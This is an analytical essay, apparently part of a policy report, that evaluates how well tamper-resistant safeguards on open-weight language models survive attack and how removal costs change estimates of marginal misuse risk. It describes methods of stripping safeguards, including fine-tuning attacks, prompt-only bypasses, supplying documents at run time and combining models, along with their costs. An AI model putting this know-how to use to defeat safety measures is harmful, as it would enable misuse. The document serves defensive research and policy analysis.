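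The average is a generous measure of a defence, however, because an attacker needs only one method that works. If 21 attacks left the biology score at 27% and five restored it to 70%, the average would still be about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues report scores near chance for nearly all attacks, but they also found that TAR was less reliable against some attacks unlike those in its training. In an earlier version, one kind of attack brought the biology score back to 58.7%. Training against that kind of attack cut the score to 29.7%. Training can therefore make TAR resist a known attack, but an attacker can look for one that its developers left out.

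TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a developer whose users can switch to a rival model. The full loss may be larger, because the general score leaves out the subjects closest to the restricted one, so a model that had forgotten much of its ordinary biology could still score well.

Where TAR withstood the attack, the attack also ruined the model's general abilities. This helps the defender because the attacker ends up with a poor model, but a legitimate user whose training data happened to include some restricted material could ruin a model in the same way. Fine-tuning on unrelated data did not cause this problem. After training on economics texts, the biology-restricted model's score rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions and only from 28.1% to 30.1% on dangerous biology.

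TAR did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model also scored lower on a test of conversation, at 6.3 instead of 8.1. The case for TAR therefore rests on its ability to restrict knowledge of particular subjects.

### How the durability claims held up

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR later in 2024 and found that prompts alone could get past the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues, who describe the criticisms in a revised version of their paper, traced this weakness to their supposedly harmless training data, which contained a significant amount of the restricted material. They say the weakness disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the models.

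Qi's team also found that the result of a 1,000-step attack depended on the order of the attacker's examples. The original tests missed this because a software bug reused orders from TAR's training. After fixing the bug, Tamirisa and colleagues found consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable results beyond that. An attacker can easily shuffle the data and try again, so TAR gives little protection against 1,000-step attacks.

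O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of the comparison of defences in *Deep Ignorance* because the method required a lot of computation and was delicate. They cite two outside evaluations in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

Other defences show the same pattern as TAR. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often claim resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. In other teams' tests, the best methods last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to seriously damage the model's general knowledge.

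Many safeguards built to survive fine-tuning fail after very little of it. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a family of techniques that try to make a finished model lose particular knowledge or resist harmful changes. Tse and colleagues put the figure as low as ten examples for some leading methods, and the examples can be unrelated to the dangerous subject. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model weapons biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. Both figures come from reviews of other people's experiments, but they make it hard to treat a low score after unlearning as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

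Attackers may not need fine-tuning to bypass these safeguards. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attackers could bypass TAR and a similar method without further training, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained both defences on general harmful requests, the use in which TAR had performed worst, so the finding is weaker evidence about TAR's restrictions on weapons knowledge.

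### Filtering the pretraining data

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. If a model never reads about a subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject from the beginning instead of recovering what it already knows. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed.

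The filter searched each document for technical terms from a list and sent any document containing at least two of them to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to remove it. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the list caught, which was 8.4% of the main training text. The full filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

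The filtered models scored no better than chance on biology questions that did not display the possible answers. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated ability on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the restricted subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best comparison methods withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't weaken the filtered models' resistance either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

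The team also trained the models on biology documents that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This added no convincing protection beyond filtering and often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess. Someone who always chose the longest answer would get 46% of the original biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Some of the knowledge that TAR seemed to suppress may have been skill at guessing.

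#### What 10,000 steps cost an attacker

The 10,000-step attack required little computing power. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or 34 processor-hours, which would cost about $100 if each processor rented for $3 an hour. The attack text amounted to about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

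They think that good training data would be harder to get. The dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they estimate that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. Text about a real weapon could be harder to collect than their fairly harmless substitute. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be much of an obstacle, and neither group measured how good the data must be for the attack to work.

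If data is the obstacle, filtering would mostly hold back people who have a computer but no specialist knowledge. Of the four groups that Tse and colleagues use, skilled developers could afford the computing but might not be able to assemble the training text. Well-resourced groups could probably do both, although a group with enough biologists to write the text would need the model's help less. Ordinary users would need someone who had paid for the work to share the result.

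The experiment also doesn't show how much fine-tuning the safeguards can withstand. The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, so a longer attack might have succeeded, and they warn that a better-designed attack could recover more within the same budget.

Several later reviews describe filtering as more durable than safeguards added after pretraining. One is the update to the *International AI Safety Report*, though Casper worked on both the update and the experiment.

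### Why halving gpt-oss's biology data did so little

OpenAI also reduced the biology in gpt-oss's pretraining text, with a much less encouraging result. It used the filters for hazardous material it had built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two were about equally good at general science and mathematics, so gpt-oss should have been worse at biology if the cut had worked. After the researchers trained both models in the same way to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on the biology tests.

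Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering produced no easy gains. They also find the result somewhat reassuring, because if removing half the data made little difference, an attacker who put it back might gain little too. That eases the earlier worry that gpt-oss had a weakness OpenAI's own fine-tuning had missed. The small difference also means the filter can't have been much of a safeguard.

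The results probably differ from those of *Deep Ignorance* largely because one team filtered more thoroughly. If 40 documents explain the same technique, halving the collection still leaves about 20, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the whole subject, even though this meant losing many harmless documents.

The comparison is also less controlled. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of the same design on filtered and unfiltered text, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini are separate products that may differ in many other ways. gpt-oss is also about 17 times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models, so its result could mean that filtering works less well at scale, that OpenAI filtered too lightly, or both. Casper and colleagues say that developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

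### Knowledge supplied at run time

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. A non-expert would find the questions hard without the summary and trivial with it. The filtered models answered them well when given the summary.

Circuit breaking helped here because models with it failed to answer correctly even when given the answer. Adding it to a filtered model covered weaknesses that filtering had left. But every defence tested failed against fine-tuning combined with the summaries, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

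People who can't change a model's weights could still carry out this kind of attack, since they only have to connect the model to a search engine or give it files. Web browsing had already contributed much of gpt-oss's improvement on OpenAI's biology tests.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model offers limited uplift in such cases, because a person could do the same search without it. That is convincing when the answer is in one short summary, but less so when a beginner has to find the right papers, notice that two of them conflict and work out which one applies. A model that knows the subject might do this better than one that doesn't, as human experts do. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested this in large models on complex real-world tasks.

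### Subjects that are hard to remove

Filtering works best on specialised facts. Two other teams filtered toxic or other harmful text out of pretraining data, and some of the resulting models were easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues tested one set of these models and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to help with a weapon but not to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. A filter for abusive language would therefore be a poor defence against harassment, and there is no obvious set of specialised facts whose removal would stop a model from writing scam emails.

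Cybersecurity is harder to classify because much of its specialised knowledge is also ordinary programming. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* gives coding as an example of a commercially valuable ability that people could also use for attacks. Casper and colleagues consider it unsolved whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive skills.

In cybersecurity, TAR kept the score near chance and lowered general accuracy by 7.5 points, the smallest loss of the three subjects. This result is inconclusive because the test used multiple-choice questions, which measure a model's knowledge of attacks but not its ability to carry them out. The general score also left out the subjects most closely related to cybersecurity, so it would probably have missed damage to the skills that programmers use most.

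Filtering pretraining text may also fail to remove hacking ability, since GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training, and a pretraining filter would not have removed anything learned then. The developer would also have to leave related exercises out of the later training. If those exercises also teach a model to find and fix bugs, customers would notice that it was worse at those tasks.

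It is also uncertain how well these safeguards would work in much larger models. The models in the TAR and *Deep Ignorance* experiments were about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2. TAR simulates attacks throughout training, so Tamirisa and colleagues needed eight high-end processors to protect a small model, and they expect larger ones to be a computational challenge. Filtering takes the developer much less computation, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. A developer might not discover that the filter had failed until the end of a long training run, and fixing it could mean starting again.

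### Measured costs of removal

The table summarizes the experiments. Where a safeguard held, the budget is the largest the experimenters tried, so removing the safeguard by the same method would take more, though another method might take less. Where a safeguard failed, the budget was enough to defeat it, but a smaller one might also have been enough. For comparison, Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's ordinary refusals for less than $0.20. Few of the figures include the cost of expertise or data, which may be the larger part of the total.

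| Safeguard and model | What it protects | Type and budget of attack | Outcome | Cost to general ability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, 8 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Fine-tuning, mostly 500 steps | Held against nearly all attacks | 7.5 to 12.6 points of accuracy | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| TAR, 8 billion | Weapons-related biology | Fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | Varied with the order of the data | 12.6 points | Tamirisa and colleagues |
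| TAR, 8 billion | Refusals | Five fine-tuning attacks | Mostly failed | Conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| TAR and a similar method, up to 8 billion | Refusals | No further training | Bypassed, to varying degrees | Some loss | Kuo and colleagues |
| Unlearning, various models | Dangerous knowledge | Fine-tuning, fewer than 100 examples | Failed | Not given | *International AI Safety Report* |
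| Leading unlearning methods | Dangerous knowledge | Fine-tuning, as few as ten unrelated examples | Failed | Not given | Tse and colleagues |
| Filtered pretraining data, 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Fine-tuning, 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, 34 processor-hours | Held | None observed | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Filtered pretraining data, 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Relevant documents supplied at run time, no training | Failed | None observed | O'Brien and colleagues |
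| Filtered data plus circuit breaking, 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | Fine-tuning combined with relevant documents | Failed | Minor | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Biology data cut by about half, gpt-oss-120b | Hazardous biology | Removal of refusals only | Biology scores similar to o4-mini's | None apparent | Wallace and colleagues |

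## How durable safeguards would change the framework's conclusions

In the experiments described above, removing a safeguard cost anywhere from a few cents for fine-tuning to the tens of thousands of dollars that O'Brien and colleagues think good training data might require. The framework by Kapoor and colleagues does not account for this cost because none of its six steps covers a model's own safeguards. If a developer could reliably raise the cost, only some of the six steps would come out differently.

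### Threats, existing risk and existing defences

In threat identification, the assessor already has to state who would misuse the model and what resources they have. With a durable safeguard, the assessor also has to compare those resources with the cost of removing it. At a removal cost of $50,000, the ordinary users and most of the skilled developers described by Tse and colleagues could not pay, while professional teams and well-resourced actors could. The assessor can exclude the groups that cannot pay only if nobody who can pay shares the modified model.

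Raising the cost of removing a safeguard stops helping once removal costs more than getting the same ability another way. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) excludes attackers who could afford to train a model from scratch or distil one. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early-2024 prices. For a model like that, a safeguard that cost $20 million to remove would protect no better than one that cost $6 million.

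The assessment needs a separate entry for accidents. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety" setting, where nobody is attacking and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse, from a "security" setting with motivated attackers. A clinic that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while training it on medical notes is in the safety setting. A safeguard might be durable enough for that clinic even if a criminal could defeat it in an afternoon.

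Durable safeguards on a new model would not change existing risk, the framework's next step, because it covers the harm that happens without open models. They would change which alternatives later assessors subtract. In the earlier series of ten releases, the best stripped model's score rose from 38 points to 58, because each stripped copy became an alternative for the next assessor to subtract. If all ten developers had used safeguards that cost $50,000 to remove, and nobody had shared a stripped copy, the best stripped model available to a person with $1,000 would still score 38. If only the tenth developer left the safeguard out, that release would raise the score available to that person from 38 to 58, and a correct assessment would attribute all 20 points to it.

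The assessor lists existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws. This list should exclude the new model's own safeguard, because the assessment already counts it when estimating marginal risk. However, a durable safeguard on an older open model would affect the comparator. A person with little money could not get a stripped copy of that model, so the rule of comparing stripped models with stripped models would not apply to that person.

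### What a $50,000 removal cost does to marginal risk

In the invented example from "Which version to assess, and against what", 20 of 100 testers complete a dangerous planning task with web search, 40 with the new model after its refusals are removed, and 38 with a rival model whose refusals are also removed. With its safeguards intact, the new model refuses everyone. Suppose the cost of removing them rises from $200 to $50,000. Removing Llama 2's safeguards cost about $200 in 2023. The table compares a person who has $1,000 with one who has $1 million.

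| Budget | Cost of stripping the new model | Gain if a stripped rival is available | Gain if there is no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $200 | 40 − 38 = 2 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| $1,000 | $50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 million | $200 | 40 − 38 = 2 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | 40 − 38 = 2 | 40 − 20 = 20 |

The person with $1,000 goes back to the best tool they can still get. If that is the rival model with its safeguards removed, the safeguard prevents a gain of 2 points, and if it is web search, 20 points. The safeguard matters most on a model that would advance the open frontier (the best that people can do with open models) and little on a model that trails it. The person with $1 million gains as much as before.

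#### Which version to test

Thinking Machines tested variants that no longer refused because, it wrote, refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard for an open-weight release". If a developer had a durable safeguard, the intact release would become the right version to assess for the person with $1,000, even one determined to do harm. The stripped version would still be the right one for the person with $1 million. The developer would still have to build a stripped copy to find out what it can do and how much it costs to make.

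If the safeguard is filtered training data, removing the model's refusals does not restore the missing knowledge, so the model without refusals might do little better than web search. To assess the risk from a well-funded actor, the assessor would then need to test a version fine-tuned to gain the missing capability.

#### When durability lowers the risk

For a group of people, the effect is roughly:

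successes prevented = people kept out × (success rate with the stripped model − success rate with their best alternative)

A durable safeguard keeps out people who want a stripped copy but can neither pay for the removal nor get a copy from someone who has. Suppose, as before, that 50 people would look for a stripped copy, and that 48 of them have small budgets. If no stripped rival were available, the release would add 10 successes without the safeguard, and the safeguard would prevent 9.6 of them. With the stripped rival available, the release would add one success without the safeguard, and the safeguard would prevent 0.96. Durability does nothing for marginal risk if the safeguard keeps no one out or if the release would add no successes without it.

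Sharing can bring the first factor to zero. A removal cost of $50,000 comes to $5 each for 10,000 people who download the result, and a seller could recover it from 1,000 customers paying $50 each. A company already sells access to a stripped copy of GLM-5.3, so such a business is plausible. But hobbyists have published thousands of stripped models largely because making one costs them almost nothing, and few would spend $50,000 on it. A higher removal cost would probably shrink the supply greatly, but the safeguard would still fail if one person per model paid that cost, whether out of generosity or for profit.

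A misuser could also get around the safeguard by combining models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers a misuser who uses a weaker open-weight model without guardrails alongside a stronger closed model with them. A durable open model could take the closed model's place, helping with the parts of a task that look innocent while a rival model with its safeguards removed did the rest. If the pair got 39 testers through the task, the person with $1,000 would gain 1 point instead of 0. Because the durable model runs on the person's own machine, no provider would be watching for suspicious patterns. The zeros in the table are therefore the best results the safeguard can achieve.

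The protection also weakens as other models come out. The welfare model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the wait for a substitute as random, so the chance that none has arrived falls exponentially with time. In the example, if a comparable model with easily removable refusals takes a year to arrive on average, there is a 37% chance that none has arrived after one year. The average gain prevented is then about 8.6 points (0.37 × 20 + 0.63 × 2), down from 20 at release. If the average wait is four months, the gain prevented after one year is about 2.9 points.

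#### Published estimates

No published analysis seems to include the dollar cost of removing safeguards in an estimate of marginal risk. O'Brien and colleagues discuss what an attack might cost but do not compare their models with the alternatives available to a misuser.

The welfare model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* comes closest. It covers each group's access to substitutes, but it represents safeguards by the share of casual misuse they deter. It assumes that this share is 62% and that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards at no cost. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing open weights with removable safeguards was the best of four policies in 43.6% of cases, and releasing them with minimal restrictions was best in 6.8%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions and are not probabilities. They illustrate that a safeguard can be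 worth having even if experts can remove it, because many misusers are not experts.

This model uses a single figure for the share of would-be misusers who are deterred. Adding the cost of removing safeguards would require replacing that figure with an estimate of how many would-be misusers have budgets below each possible cost. Nobody appears to have data on those budgets.

### Adapting defences and stating the uncertainty

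In the fifth step, the assessor estimates how defences could adapt. A durable safeguard is a new kind of defence for an open model, and it mainly gives other defenders more time. In the example, DNA suppliers or email providers would have until someone shares a copy with the safeguard removed, or a comparable rival model appears, to prepare for what a person with $1,000 could do.

Making safeguards harder to remove would also make other defences more practical. Tse and colleagues see model-hosting sites as the natural place for access controls once a developer has published the weights. A site might be able to keep up if it had to deal with only a handful of copies stripped of their safeguards instead of thousands, although anyone who had saved a copy could upload it again.

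In the last step, the assessor's stated uncertainties and assumptions would have to include the resources needed to remove the safeguards. A successful test attack puts an upper limit on those resources, while a failed one shows only that the testers' own methods don't work with the resources they used.

The published figures are also hard to convert into money. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure attacks in different units, such as tokens, steps, computing power or effort, and that the results are sensitive to the attacker's settings. They consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to matter. Tests have also focused on fine-tuning, but merging two models or compressing one to fit a smaller machine can weaken safeguards too.

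Rosati and colleagues attacked TAR in a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and found that the result depended heavily on the attacker's training settings. Under the gentlest training they tried, TAR held for 510 steps, and the model scored 31% on questions about dangerous biology. Under four faster settings, TAR failed after an average of 66 to 126 steps, and the score rose to between 61% and 64%. A developer who reported only the gentlest test would have overstated severalfold how much training it takes to remove the safeguard.

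Kapoor and colleagues recommend that open developers disclose which safety practices they have followed and which they leave to others. For a durable safeguard, developers could also disclose which attacks the testers tried, how much they spent and when they stopped. The assessor could then give the gain as a range. If there is a 30% chance that someone will find a $200 method within a year, and no rival appears, the expected gain for the person with $1,000 is 6 points at the end of that year (0.3 × 20) instead of 0.

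### The framework's two cases

#### Intimate imagery

Durable safeguards would change very little in the case where Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk because, as they noted, people will keep misusing the image models already released. A rival model with its safeguards removed already exists, runs on a phone or laptop, and is good enough for the purpose. A durable safeguard on the next image model would matter only if that model offered abusers something clearly better, such as convincing video made from a single photograph.

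Because abusers fine-tune these models to depict a particular person, the safeguard would also have to stop the model from learning new faces, not just preserve its refusals. That would block harmless uses too, such as a family making a birthday picture. The estimate that biology safeguards would be hard to remove depends on the difficulty of collecting good training data, whereas an abuser who knows the victim, or finds her social media account, already has the photographs.

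Kapoor and colleagues' verdict on imagery, and their advice on countering it, would therefore stand.

#### Vulnerability detection

New open models still add ability in vulnerability detection. GLM-5.3 built working attacks that the open-weight Kimi K3 could not, so a durable safeguard on GLM-5.3 could have prevented a large gain in what attackers can do. But defenders need the same skill, so a safeguard that stopped GLM-5.3 from finding flaws for criminals would also stop it from finding them for volunteers who maintain small open-source projects.

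A removal cost might even favour attackers. A criminal group with $1 million could pay $50,000 to restore the skill, but the volunteer could not. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* proves a similar result, that withholding a model gives adversaries an advantage in access whenever they obtain substitutes faster than defenders do.

In the paper's framework, the ability a release adds to a group is the AI model's usefulness to that group multiplied by the chance that the group has no substitute yet. With the paper's illustrative numbers, this comes to about 0.47 for defenders (0.95 × 0.50) and 0.43 for sophisticated adversaries (1.10 × 0.39) one year after an ordinary open release. If the release included a durable safeguard that only the adversaries had the resources to remove, they would still gain 0.43 and the defenders would gain nothing.

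*Who Does Withholding Delay?* also has a formula for whether safeguards do more good than harm. It adds the misuse they deter to any permanent losses they prevent, then subtracts lost defensive work and other lost benefits. The paper assumes that safeguards hamper 13% of defensive work. With its other numbers, and assuming that each unit of defensive ability prevents one unit of harm, safeguards stop being worthwhile when they hamper about 25%. If they deterred all casual misuse instead of 62%, the limit would be about 41%. The inputs are guesses, but a safeguard that removed hacking skill could easily hamper more defensive work than either limit allows, because defenders could not switch it off.

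Tse and colleagues mention a possible solution. Some researchers are trying to confine selected abilities, such as hacking, to separate modules during a model's original training. A developer could then publish the model without the hacking module and give that module only to vetted defenders. So far researchers have done this only at small scale, and the volunteer would still depend on the developer's vetting.

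Durable safeguards suit the risk of biological weapons much better than either of the framework's worked cases. Few legitimate users need the most dangerous knowledge, it is specialised enough to filter out, and defenders lose little when a general-purpose model lacks it.

### Whether durability justifies releasing stronger models

*Beyond the Binary* presents durable safeguards as a way to accommodate increasingly advanced open-weight models while managing their risks. It calls on developers to build protections that keep working after others distribute and modify a model, and describes TAR as promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

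A related argument comes from research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers arguing that resistance to many different kinds of tampering would be convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability altogether. A developer with such evidence could publish a model that is excellent at chemistry homework but can't help make chemical weapons. O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious about their own methods, which they call "useful – but not unbreakable" for open-weight models.

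Several researchers doubt that such evidence is reliable. Tse and colleagues warn that testing methods can mislead reviewers into thinking safeguards are more durable than they are. Gomes values safeguards in the model only as one layer among several.

Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical reason for doubt. Fine-tuning is slow when a small change to the weights causes a large change in the model's errors, because training then has to proceed in tiny steps. Their method, SpecDef, slows ordinary fine-tuning by making the model more sensitive in this way without changing its answers. It takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model. But they prove that an attacker who knows enough about such a defence can restore normal training speed, with extra computation that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that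 work by slowing training down. Filtering instead leaves knowledge out of the model, so the proof does not obviously apply to it.

If a developer relies on a safeguard that turns out not to be durable, it can add more risk than if it had released a weaker model. Suppose there is no rival model, web search scores 20, and the developer can publish either of two models. The weaker one scores 40 when stripped and has ordinary refusals, so everyone who wants a stripped copy gains 20 points over web search. The stronger one scores 60 when stripped, and its safeguard costs $50,000 to remove. A misuser with $1,000 gains nothing from the stronger model while the safeguard holds, but gains 40 points if someone finds a cheap way to remove it. The stronger model therefore gives such misusers a larger average gain than the weaker one if the chance of that discovery is above one half.

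The chance that the safeguards fail grows with time because anyone with the weights can keep trying to remove them. If the chance is 20% each year, the cumulative chance reaches 49% after three years and 59% after four. For the person with $1 million, the stronger model adds 40 points instead of 20 from the first day. If the developer would otherwise have published neither model, any chance of failure adds risk.

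The argument for releasing stronger models is therefore convincing only where misusers with large budgets account for little of the risk, or where the model would be acceptable without its safeguards. Scams may meet the first condition, since they depend on large numbers of people with modest budgets. Attacks that could kill many people do not, because a few well-funded groups could account for most of the risk.

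Tse and colleagues' own standard leads to a similar result, because a well-resourced actor could easily pay $50,000. They say tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard take effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. A safeguard that achieved this would approach the ceiling on useful durability, and the stripped model would matter mainly for actors who could build a comparable one themselves.
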